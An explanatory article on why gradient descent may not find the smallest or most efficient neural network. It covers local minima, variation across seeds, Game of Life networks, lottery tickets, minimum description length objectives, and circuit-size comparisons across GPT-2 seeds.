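# Why gradient descent may not find the most efficient solution: variation across random seeds and training phases in neural networks

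## What training searches for, and what "most efficient" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple units (neurons) to produce an output, such as a label. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a threshold. A training program starts the weights at small random values and changes them a little at a time, so that the network's outputs on a set of training examples move closer to the correct ones. The standard method for making these changes is gradient descent. It works by local improvement, and a long series of local improvements is not guaranteed to end at the best network that the architecture (the layout of units and connections) allows.

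Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote that the most obvious drawback of their procedure was that it was not guaranteed to find the best solution, but that their networks very rarely got stuck anywhere much worse. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, take much the same view, that there is still no guarantee but large networks still mostly train well. How reassuring this is depends on what "best" means.

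### The gradient step, Adam and the seed

Training tries to lower a single number, the loss, which measures error on the training data and sometimes includes a penalty. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. One step of gradient descent is then

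new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Each step of gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that would lower the loss. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the estimate is noisy.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a variant that, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), remains one of the most common choices. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope g and a running average v of its square. With the default settings:

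m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

weight ← weight − 0.001 × m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)

Before the last line, Adam rescales m and v to correct for starting them at zero. The averaging smooths out noise and gives the motion some momentum. The division gives every weight its own step size, so a weight with consistently tiny slopes travels about as far as one with large slopes. On the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so every weight with a nonzero slope moves by about 0.001, however steep that slope is.

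Adam can therefore follow a different path from plain gradient descent and sometimes reach a different solution. But both methods use only local information, the slopes at points the run has visited. Kingma and Ba's convergence proof for Adam covers convex losses, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, and they state that it does not extend to the non-convex losses of multi-layer networks.

A run is one complete training of one network, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices. According to Summers and Dinneen (2021) in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, these choices include the initialisation (the starting values of the weights), the order of the data, random alterations of the training examples, and random operations inside the network such as dropout, which switches units off. Even with the same seed, some low-level routines on graphics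 processors give slightly different results each time in exchange for speed. The only remedy is to turn that behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library Summers and Dinneen tested.

Such tiny differences can have large effects. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network had 41% accuracy and the other 31%. Both finished near 90%, but when they repeated this with many different single-weight changes, the final results varied about as much as they did across fresh seeds. So there is no reason to expect seed 8 to give a network similar to seed 7's. Researchers dispute how much such details determine the final network, and a later section on path dependence covers that dispute.

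### A loss with two minima

One weight is enough to show how the start can decide the outcome. Take the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w.

The squared term makes two equally deep valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, and the term 0.3w makes the left one lower. The slope, 4w³ − 4w + 0.3, is zero at three points. The better minimum is near w = −1.04, where L is about −0.31, and the worse one is near w = 0.96, where L is about 0.29. The peak between them is near w = 0.075, where L is about 1.01.

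Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 settles in a different valley from each of two starting points. At w = 0.5 the slope is −1.2, so the first step moves the weight to 0.56 and the next to about 0.62. After twenty steps it has settled at 0.96. At w = −0.5 the slope is 1.8, so the weight moves to −0.59, then to about −0.68, and settles at −1.04. At 0.96 the slope is zero and any small move raises the loss, so this point is a local minimum. Nothing measurable there indicates that a better valley exists on the other side of the ridge.

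A minimum's basin is the set of starting points that lead down to it. If starts are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the better minimum's basin covers everything left of the ridge, which is 2.075 out of 4, or about 52%. So a minimum can be lower by 0.6 without having a much wider basin. Basins also depend on the method. If the step size is doubled to 0.1, a start at −2, where the slope is −23.7, jumps the ridge to 0.37 in a single step and ends in the worse minimum.

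Real networks, even tiny ones, have such traps too. Sontag and Sussmann's *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* constructs a set of 125 training examples for which a network with no hidden layer, four weights and a threshold has a local minimum that is not global.

### What spare weights change

Extra weights may give gradient descent a way around a ridge that would block it in one dimension. Rumelhart and colleagues used this to explain why they had met poor minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They reasoned that a few extra connections opened paths around the barriers. A network with more weights than it needs to represent a solution is called overparameterised, and most modern networks have far more than they need.

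Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this effect. They trained one small network to match the outputs of another of the same form, so copying the other network's weights would have been a perfect solution. For each size, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. With 6 neurons in each network, 0.3% of the runs ended in a worse minimum; with 10 neurons the share was 34.6%, and with 20 it was 94%. When they gave the trained network one spare neuron, using 20 to match 19, about half the runs still got trapped. With two or more spare neurons, no runs got trapped at any size they tried, up to 20 neurons. These are small networks on artificial data, but the pattern is very clear and agrees with the remark from 1986. However, the network now reaches a low loss with more neurons than the task requires.

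Larger networks also gave encouraging results. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Seven well-performing models showed few obstacles on that line, and solutions from different seeds seemed to be of similar quality. But a smooth path does not rule out a better solution elsewhere. In the two-minimum example, the loss also falls smoothly from 0.5 to 0.96, which is still the wrong valley. The 2014 paper notes that it considered only networks that already performed very well, and Pascanu and colleagues note that Frankle later questioned its result.

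### Circuits

To compare how many components networks use, we need to know which components do what. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features (patterns to which a neuron or combination of neurons responds) together with the weighted connections between them. In their standard example, from an image classifier, neurons that respond to curves at a given angle take their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and feed later neurons that respond to circles and other curved shapes. They understood the wiring well enough to set a curve detector's weights by hand and get behaviour close to the original's. A circuit carries out one computation, and two networks with identical outputs can have circuits of very different sizes.

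### Four meanings of the best solution

"The best network" can mean the one with the lowest training loss, the one with the best test performance (accuracy or loss on examples not used in training), or the most efficient one. Efficiency depends on which resource is being measured. The most efficient network can be the one that does the job with the fewest weights or components, or the one that gives the same output with the smallest weights, usually measured by the sum of their squares.

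The solution with the fewest nonzero weights can differ from the one with the smallest weights, even in a model with just two weights. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in every training example both inputs equal the same number x and the correct output is 2x. Any two weights that add up to 2 give zero training loss, so the loss does not distinguish between such pairs. The pair (2, 0) has only one nonzero weight, but its sum of squares is 4, while (1, 1) uses both weights and has a sum of squares of only 2.

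Either pair can perform better at test time. If the second input reads zero after training, (2, 0) still gives the right answer, while (1, 1) gives half of it. If instead both inputs pick up independent noise of equal size, the noise partly cancels under (1, 1), and its squared error is on average half that of (2, 0).

The lowest training loss also doesn't ensure the best test performance. Suppose we add a third input that equals 1 in only one training example, and that example's label is wrong, too high by 1. Setting the third weight to 1 reduces the training loss to zero, but the model's predictions are then too high for every later example where that input is 1.

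In the two-weight case, the inputs are equal, so both weights always have the same slope and gradient descent never changes the difference between them. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8). To reach (2, 0), the weights would have to start with a difference of exactly 2, far outside the usual small starting values. Training from zero therefore finds the most efficient solution in one sense but not the other, and the loss contains no penalty that would explain either result. Pascanu and colleagues describe a similar tendency in large networks: there are so many minima that one is likely to lie near the start, and if the start is near zero, a nearby solution has small weights.

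### Three ways to miss it

A run may start in the wrong basin, as did the run from 0.5 and 94% of Safran and Shamir's 20-neuron runs. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) cites another example, Steinwart's observation that two-layer networks with a standard initialisation often get stuck in bad minima on one-dimensional data. Using a different seed may be enough to fix this problem.

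Sometimes a different seed does not help, because no sequence of individually useful steps leads to the good solution. Suppose a mechanism has two parts with weights a and b, and each part does nothing until its weight exceeds 1. The loss could be (1 − r(a)·r(b))², where r(z) is z − 1 for z above 1 and zero otherwise. This loss is zero at a = b = 2, but when either weight is below 1, both slopes are zero and gradient descent does not move. Every initialisation with small weights therefore stays where it starts, whatever the seed.

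Real networks rarely face this obstacle in such an extreme form, and it is easy to overestimate. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, gradient descent found what they called an elegant solution with just two hidden units, even though no single input carries any evidence about the answer and partial solutions might therefore be expected not to reduce the error. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives each half-pattern its own sum, so only a mirror image cancels it. Networks trained on the Game of Life, the subject of the next section, are less successful.

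The remaining possibility is that the loss does not reward the kind of efficiency in question. Training can then reach the lowest possible loss without being steered toward a smaller solution. Some kinds of efficiency are easy to add to the loss. A penalty on squared weights has a slope everywhere, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has a similar effect. Rumelhart and colleagues used weight decay in 1986, at 0.2% per step. In the two-weight model, both methods favour (1, 1), which does not help if the goal is to use a single weight. The number of nonzero weights is harder to add because it changes in jumps, which give gradient descent no slope to follow.

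Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. To force the models to use few weights, they set all but the largest to zero after each training step, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. At equal loss in the original training, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense ones. The exact factor depends on their search method, which they call imperfect, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by the search alone. Ordinary training had reached the same loss with far larger circuits, and the loss did not reward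 smaller ones.

The sparse models that had small circuits used other resources less efficiently. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser raised its loss, and Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy.

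## Efficient networks that exist but are seldom found

Researchers can show that training has missed a smaller network only if they know that one exists, and for most tasks they don't. Conway's Game of Life is an exception because its rule is so short that a person can write down the weights of a network that follows it exactly. Researchers can then count how often networks of that size learn the rule through training.

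### The Game of Life in 25 weights

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each alive (1) or dead (0). At each step, a cell will be alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, will keep its current state if exactly two are, and will be dead otherwise.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, built a three-layer convolutional network for this rule, which applies the same small filters at every position on the grid. The first layer has two filters, each covering a 3×3 patch with nine weights and a bias, a constant added to the sum and counted here as a weight. Each filter's result passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second layer combines the two results using two weights and a bias, followed by another ReLU. An output neuron with one weight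 and one bias then uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. The network has 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 weights in total.

Springer and Kenyon's appendix gives values for these weights that solve the task. If N is the number of living neighbours and c is the cell's current state, the hidden layers compute

A = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

B = ReLU(N + c − 2)

H = ReLU(B − 10A)

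and H is 1 exactly when the cell should be alive:

| Living neighbours (N) | Cell now (c) | A | B | B − 10A | H | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −8 | 0 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | 0 | dead |

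Filter B becomes active when the patch contains at least three living cells. Filter A becomes active when there are too many, and its weight of −10 then overrides B. The 0.1 handles the case of a living cell with three neighbours, where B is 2 and must be reduced to 1. The output neuron computes 40H − 20, which the sigmoid turns into almost exactly 0 or 1.

Springer and Kenyon call this design minimal, but only among plain layered ReLU networks. One of their reviewers pointed out a smaller network with a less common layout.

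### How often training finds a solution

Springer and Kenyon used Adam to train 64 copies of the 25-weight network, each starting from different random weights, on a million random boards whose share of living cells was spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They counted a run as successful only if the network reached perfect accuracy, and 3 of the 64 (4.7%) did. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

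The success rate passed 50% only with three times as many filters in both hidden layers, which increased the number of weights from 25 to 85. Other networks had to predict several steps ahead, using stacked copies of the hidden layers. Hand-set weights again work perfectly for this task, but none of the minimal networks learned to predict two or more steps. Two-step networks needed four times the minimal width to succeed more than half the time. Networks for three, four or five steps did not succeed that often even at 24 times the minimal width, the widest tried.

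The wiring of the 25-weight network explains some of its training failures. Everything passes through the single neuron in the second layer, whose two inputs are never negative. If that neuron's two weights and its bias all start out negative, it outputs zero on every board. The gradient is then zero for every weight except the output bias, so training can only learn one fixed prediction for all cells. If the three signs are random, this happens in one start out of eight. That is far below the 95% failure rate, so most of the failures need another explanation.

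Springer and Kenyon also took the starting weights of a successful run, flipped the signs of a few at random and trained again, 128 times for each number of flips. About 20% of the runs failed after one flip, and more than half failed after four to six. They interpret this as high sensitivity to the starting weights. But the success rate of about 80% after one flip is far above the 5% for a fresh start, so if this one start is typical, successful starting weights probably fill a region rather than being isolated points.

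Flipping the sign of one weight in the finished network did much more damage, and about 90% of the runs then failed to relearn the rule. Starting with 24 of the 25 weights intact was therefore barely better than starting with random weights.

The success rate also depends on the density of living cells in the training boards. When each cell was alive with probability 0.35, the minimal network succeeded in 14% of runs, about three times the rate at 0.30 and twice the rate at 0.40. Springer and Kenyon suspect that boards near this density contain more of the informative cases, which are cells with exactly two or three living neighbours.

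Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, got higher success rates from a 23-weight version without the output neuron. They did 100 runs per setting on random boards with 38% of cells alive. With Adam, 24% of the ReLU networks learned one step. When they replaced the first layer's ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, 89% did. At two steps, 2% of their minimal networks succeeded with ReLU and 15% with tanh, and training on a single hand-designed board raised the tanh figure to 68%. So the failure of every minimal two-step network in 2020 was specific to that set-up. At three steps, however, none of their networks succeeded.

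Across ten optimisers, the share of runs that succeeded at one-step prediction from random boards ranged from 3% to 24% for ReLU networks and from 47% to 92% for tanh networks.

### The same optimiser with different units

In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept Adam and the minimal three-layer layout and changed only the nonlinear function in the two hidden layers.

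| Function in the hidden layers | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | 0 of 16 |
| CELU (a ReLU with a curved negative side) | 1 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (small fixed slope for negative inputs) | 4 of 16 |
| Absolute value | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU with a shallow dip) | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 15 of 16 |
| Parametric ReLU (learnable slope for negative inputs) | 124 of 128 |
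| Quadratic with learnable coefficients | 128 of 128 |

The learnable functions bring the total to 28 weights with the parametric ReLU and 34 with the quadratic, but the extra weights do not explain the success. Ahmed and Davis froze the five weights in the last two layers at their random starting values, which left 23 trainable weights with the parametric ReLU and 29 with the quadratic, and both versions succeeded in all 128 runs.

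The 0 of 16 for ReLU is compatible with the 3 of 64 from 2020, because if the true success rate is 5%, sixteen runs in a row will all fail about 44% of the time. The set-up also changed. Ahmed and Davis joined opposite edges of the board, whereas Springer and Kenyon treated everything outside it as dead. Ahmed and Davis also made half the cells alive on average and stopped a run once it had perfect accuracy on a fixed set of 304 boards. The tanh results are harder to reconcile, with 0 of 16 here and 89% for Bibin and Dereventsov. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer, with a different loss and a different density, and nobody has tested which of these changes explains the gap.

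One filter with one quadratic is enough for the whole rule. The filter computes the sum s = N + c/2, which is 2.5, 3 or 3.5 for every cell that should be alive in the next step, and at most 2 or at least 4 for every other cell. So 0.6 − (s − 3)² is positive exactly when the cell should be alive. A ReLU network has to build the quadratic's hump from two separate bends that must line up.

Ahmed and Davis partly attribute success to smoothness, but the table doesn't support this very well, since sigmoid and tanh are smooth and never succeeded. A better predictor is whether the function can go down as well as up, as the rule itself does when the number of neighbours grows. The parametric ReLU with its slope fixed at 0.25 is an exception, since it only goes up but succeeded in 59% of runs.

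The failures on Life come from the combination of optimiser, units, starting weights and training data, not from gradient descent alone. With the same algorithm and step size, changing the units took training from no successes to 128 out of 128. Still, none of these experiments made training reliably find the 25-weight ReLU network, even though it exists. Ahmed and Davis got around the problem by using a different network, which they could choose well because they already knew the rule. Someone facing an unknown rule would have to guess, and even the good choices failed under some conditions. With 90% of cells alive at the start, the parametric ReLU succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs.

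### Traps in networks of exactly the right size

Safran and Shamir found similar failures on a smooth task, so they are not limited to tasks like Life, which is discrete and requires every cell to be right. They used the copying task from the previous section, in which a "student" network is trained to copy a "teacher". The teacher takes random inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and outputs a sum of ReLUs, each responding to the input along its own direction, with all the directions at right angles to one another.

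The table below shows how the share of trapped runs grows with size and how one spare neuron changes that share. Each entry is based on 1,000 runs.

| Neurons in the teacher | Runs trapped, student of equal size | Runs trapped, student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
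| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Adding one extra neuron nearly stops training from getting stuck in poor local minima when the teacher network is small, but it helps less as the teacher grows. Two extra neurons were enough at every size Safran and Shamir tried, though they say poor local minima may still exist in larger networks.

A run that has stopped improving may just be on a very flat slope, so they also proved that the traps are real local minima, for students and teachers of equal size from 6 to 20 neurons. They ran gradient descent until the slope was nearly zero. Then they used computer arithmetic without rounding errors to show that the loss curves upward in every direction at that point and that this curvature cannot change quickly nearby. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside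 the sphere. In the six-neuron case, this minimum is at most about a ten-millionth away from where the run stopped, and its loss is about 0.025, while a perfect student has a loss of zero.

At this minimum, five of the student's neurons each copy one teacher neuron almost exactly, but with a small added component in the direction of the sixth teacher neuron. Together, the five reproduce most of the sixth neuron's contribution. The remaining student neuron points away from the sixth teacher neuron. To reach the perfect solution, it would have to reverse direction while the other five lost their added components, and every small step that way raises the loss.

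Students caught in these traps still fit the teacher fairly well. With six neurons, a student that always output the teacher's average would have a loss of about 1.02, and the trapped student removes about 97.5% of that error. With 20 neurons, it removes about 99%. Gradient descent very often misses the best solution here but finds a fairly good one, which is close to what Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986.

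### What extra width does and does not fix

All these failures occur in networks with barely enough capacity for their task, which people rarely train in practice. The theory is much more encouraging for large networks. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* lists several proofs from 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent very probably reaches the lowest possible training loss when the neurons far outnumber the training examples, under mild conditions on the data. The experiments in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* also found only minor obstacles on straight-line paths. These were one wide, low barrier near the start of the path for a convolutional network and a poor local minimum in another model, which training went around. The paper attributes the success of gradient descent to the tasks being relatively easy to optimise,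 and suggests that very large networks are probably easier still.

Width does not guarantee a low training loss on every data set. The inconsistency paper's main result is a proof that networks with a common initialisation get stuck at a poor fit on certain data sets. With a single number as input, each ReLU puts one bend in the network's output, and this initialisation places every bend at zero. The paper's example has no data between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bends stay between −0.2 and 0.2 throughout training. The network can therefore only fit one straight line to the data on the left and another to the data on the right, although the data are curved on both sides. The proof covers networks with fewer neurons than examples, but the paper also shows that such data sets exist for overparameterised networks. Spreading the bends out at the start, as Steinwart has suggested, would address this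 particular problem.

The case for wide networks is generally strong if "best" means the lowest training loss, but it doesn't bear on efficiency in the number of weights. An 85-weight network that learns Life makes no more errors than the 25-weight one, but it uses over three times as many weights. The proofs assume even more surplus weights, and a smooth path to a large solution is not evidence that gradient descent can reach a small one.

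### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains small subnetworks ("winning tickets") that, by luck, have starting weights that let them match the full network's performance when trained alone. Springer and Kenyon use this idea to explain their results. If success depends on lucky starting weights, a wider network has more chances to contain a subnetwork with them.

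A rough count shows the explanation is at least possible. Tripling the width gives six filters in the first layer and three neurons in the second, so there are 15 pairs of filters and 45 ways to pick out a network of the minimal shape. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of being lucky, at least one would be lucky in about 89% of starts. If the wide network only amounted to three separate draws, the figure would be 13%. Because the 45 subnetworks share parts, the true rate should fall between these figures, and Springer and Kenyon found a success rate above 50% at this width. But these numbers also fit other explanations, such as extra weights opening paths around barriers. A more direct test, which their experiments did not include, would be to prune the successful wide networks and see whether a working 25-weight network remains.

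The hypothesis combines an experimental finding with an interpretation. Researchers can often remove 90% or more of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance, and none of the work on Life challenges this finding. The interpretation, that large networks learn well because they contain more tickets, is still disputed as of 2026. Ahmed and Davis object to it as an account of Life because it makes learning depend on luck and scale, whereas their minimal networks learned reliably without either. I think their results show that scale is unnecessary for this task when the units suit it.

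 They leave open why width helps so much when the units are ReLUs.

### When the correct network is not an optimum

The hand-set network for the Game of Life has almost zero loss, so the difficulty is reaching it through training. In other cases, a correct network exists but has a higher loss than some other network, so even a perfect search for the lowest loss would not select it.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, showed this with a simple language whose strings are a's followed by an equal number of b's. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one symbol at a time, carries a memory forward and predicts the next symbol. They set its weights by hand so that the memory counts up for each a and down for each b. This network was correct on every test string, up to 1,500 a's. Their best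 trained network first failed at 73 a's, just beyond the longest strings they had used to monitor training, which had 71.

The usual loss for such a task measures how much probability the network gave to each symbol that actually came next. Lan and colleagues found that their correct network is not an optimum of this loss, because the training data are a finite sample. Suppose the true chance that the a's end at a certain point is 30%, but in the sample they end there 32% of the time. A network that outputs 32% then has a lower training loss than one that outputs 30%, so gradient descent that starts at the correct network will move away from it.

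The standard remedy is to penalize the size of the weights, either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Neither penalty made the correct network an optimum. This is not very surprising, because such penalties pull every nonzero weight towards zero and so shift the optimum at least slightly in almost any model. The more important question is whether the shifted network still works.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested this by starting training at a correct network. On three simple languages, gradient descent drifted away from the correct solution and made the test loss worse, whether they used L1, L2 or no penalty. In a related experiment, they replaced gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. When it could change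 only the weights, the test loss on strings of matched parentheses ended only 1.1% to 1.3% above the best possible value. When it could also add neurons and connections, the loss ended 7.5% to 15.1% above that value. These averages give little weight to long strings, which are rare, so they may understate how far a network is from counting properly.

Both groups of researchers propose a different objective, minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, and simple fractions take fewer bits. In their code, 1/10 takes 13 bits, while 1117/50,000 (0.02234) takes 57. An L2 penalty favors 0.02234 instead because it is smaller. Under the new objective, adjusting a probability from 30% to 32% has to save more bits on the data than it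 adds to the weights. With a modest sample it usually doesn't, so the correct LSTM is an optimum.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already used this objective to obtain small networks for several such languages and for addition, and proved some of them correct for inputs of any length. Abudy and colleagues found that the objective usually preserved the correct networks they started from, and that it shrank some bulky hand-built ones to half their size or less. The network for nested sums shrank from 967 to 431 bits with almost no change in test loss. The network for a small fragment of English shrank from 870 to 414 bits, but the smaller network gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur.

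Changing the objective also brings back the search problem. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of bits in a fraction because that number, like the number of nonzero weights, changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm. They report that the 2021 method failed on a harder language, with two kinds of brackets, because its search was too limited.

### A case where gradient descent finds the smallest solution

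Gradient descent can also find solutions of the smallest possible size every time. *Gradient descent reliably finds depth- and gate-optimal circuits for generic unitaries* (Meiburg and Gomathi, 2026) gives an example from quantum computing. A quantum circuit applies a series of gates to qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and its overall effect is a matrix called a unitary. The task is to build a circuit that produces a given unitary with as few gates as possible. Meiburg and Gomathi fix the circuit's skeleton, meaning which pairs of qubits interact in each layer, and use gradient descent to set the angles of the single-qubit gates between these interactions.

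The circuit has few angles to spare. A unitary on four qubits has 255 free parameters, apart from an overall phase that has no physical effect. A circuit with ℓ layers has (2ℓ + 1) × 4 useful angles, so 31 layers provide 252, which is too few, and 32 layers provide 260. With 32 layers, gradient descent found a solution for each of about 100 random four-qubit targets. It also succeeded on all of about 200 two-qubit and 30 six-qubit targets. Six qubits require 4,095 parameters, and the circuit had 4,098.

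Earlier researchers had often failed at these sizes and used larger circuits to compensate. Meiburg and Gomathi trace those failures to randomly chosen skeletons. If the same two qubits interact three times in a row, 18 angles go into an operation that has only 15 free parameters. The extra angles are wasted, and the circuit as a whole is left with too few useful ones. Their own skeletons cycle through every possible pairing before repeating one. By counting wasted angles, they predict that 31.9% of random skeletons with three qubits and 14 interactions will work, which agrees well with the earlier experiments.

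So a network or circuit with almost no spare parameters is not always hard to train. But these targets were random, and a random unitary almost never has a circuit shorter than the minimum set by parameter counting. Unitaries from actual programs often do, and finding those shorter circuits means choosing the skeleton as well as the angles. Meiburg and Gomathi tried several ways of changing the skeleton during gradient descent to make circuits smaller, but none noticeably helped.

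## Networks that perform equally well but work differently

Two networks that both reach 100% accuracy on the Game of Life may still compute their answers in different ways. Because neither makes errors that could reveal the difference, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared such networks by changing their internal values and checking how the answers changed.

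Researchers cannot always tell how a network works from its outputs alone, and may have to look inside it. He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network of the kind they analysed (noisy on-off units with connections that loop back) has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs at any one chosen delay.

### Finding where a network stores parity

For their simplest test on trained networks, He and colleagues used parity, which is whether the number of 1s read so far is odd or even. They trained 30 small recurrent networks from different seeds. Each network reads six bits one at a time and carries the values of its six hidden units from one bit to the next. All 30 gave the right answer on all 64 possible sequences.

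To find out which hidden units store the parity, they used an interchange intervention, which copies some internal values from one input to another. For example:

1. The network reads the "base" bits 1 0 0. The parity is odd.
2. Separately, the same network reads the "donor" bits 1 1 0. The parity is even.
3. The researchers take the hidden units as they stood after the base and overwrite some of them, say units 2 and 5, with the donor's values.
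4. The network continues from this mixed state and reads three more bits, 0 1 0.

Without step 3, the network receives two 1s in total and outputs "even". With step 3, if units 2 and 5 store the parity, the network continues as though it had received the donor, which makes three 1s, and outputs "odd". If the parity is stored elsewhere, the output stays "even".

He and colleagues did this for every set of units and all 512 combinations of base, donor and final bits. They define circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that makes the answer follow the donor in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. In half of the combinations, the base and donor have the same parity, so the swap should not change the answer. A score above 90% therefore means the swap worked in at least 80% of the cases where it should have changed the answer.

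At this threshold, 10 of the 30 networks had a circuit size of 2, 19 had a size of 3, and one had a size of 4, but these differences did not show up in their accuracy.

Circuit size also changed within individual networks during training. In one network, it fell from 4 to 3 between steps 100 and 200. That network got 63 of the 64 sequences right at step 100. He and colleagues interpolated linearly between its weights at the two steps and found that accuracy was already 100% on both sides of the point where the circuit size changed.

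Circuit size counts the units that carry the parity at one moment, and leaves out whatever the network needs to compute it. All 30 networks have the same number of units and weights, so a network with a circuit size of 2 is no smaller than one with a circuit size of 4 and takes no less computation to run.

### The same test on GPT-2

He and colleagues then studied language models with the design of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The design has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. They compared OpenAI's model with five Stanford models that differ from one another only in their random seed.

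The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The researchers paired each sentence with a donor sentence that had a different answer. In this example, Mary gives the drink in the donor sentence, so the answer is John. They replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs on the donor sentence, and counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer. They used 2,048 pairs.

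| Model | Accuracy | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% | Smallest set at 90% (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |
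| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

All five seeds have the same circuit size at the 90% threshold and differ only at 95%. OpenAI's model needs more heads at both thresholds, but its training recipe was also different, so the seed may not explain the larger circuit.

The counts for seeds 49 and 343 are also less certain than they look. They are exact for these 2,048 sentence pairs, but those are a sample of all possible pairs. For a success rate of 90.5%, the usual margin of error with that many pairs is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate for seed 343 could be below 90%. Smaller samples produce more errors. He and colleagues set thresholds half a percentage point above what the best set of heads could reach. When they estimated success rates from 100 sentence pairs, as researchers commonly do, the estimates wrongly put some set above the threshold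 38% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, this fell to 16%.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because reordering the heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The different head numbers in the last column of the table are therefore not evidence that the models work differently. The layer is more informative, and here the seeds are fairly similar. Each pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. The success rates of the pairs, which range from 90.5% to 97.5%, are better evidence that the models work somewhat differently.

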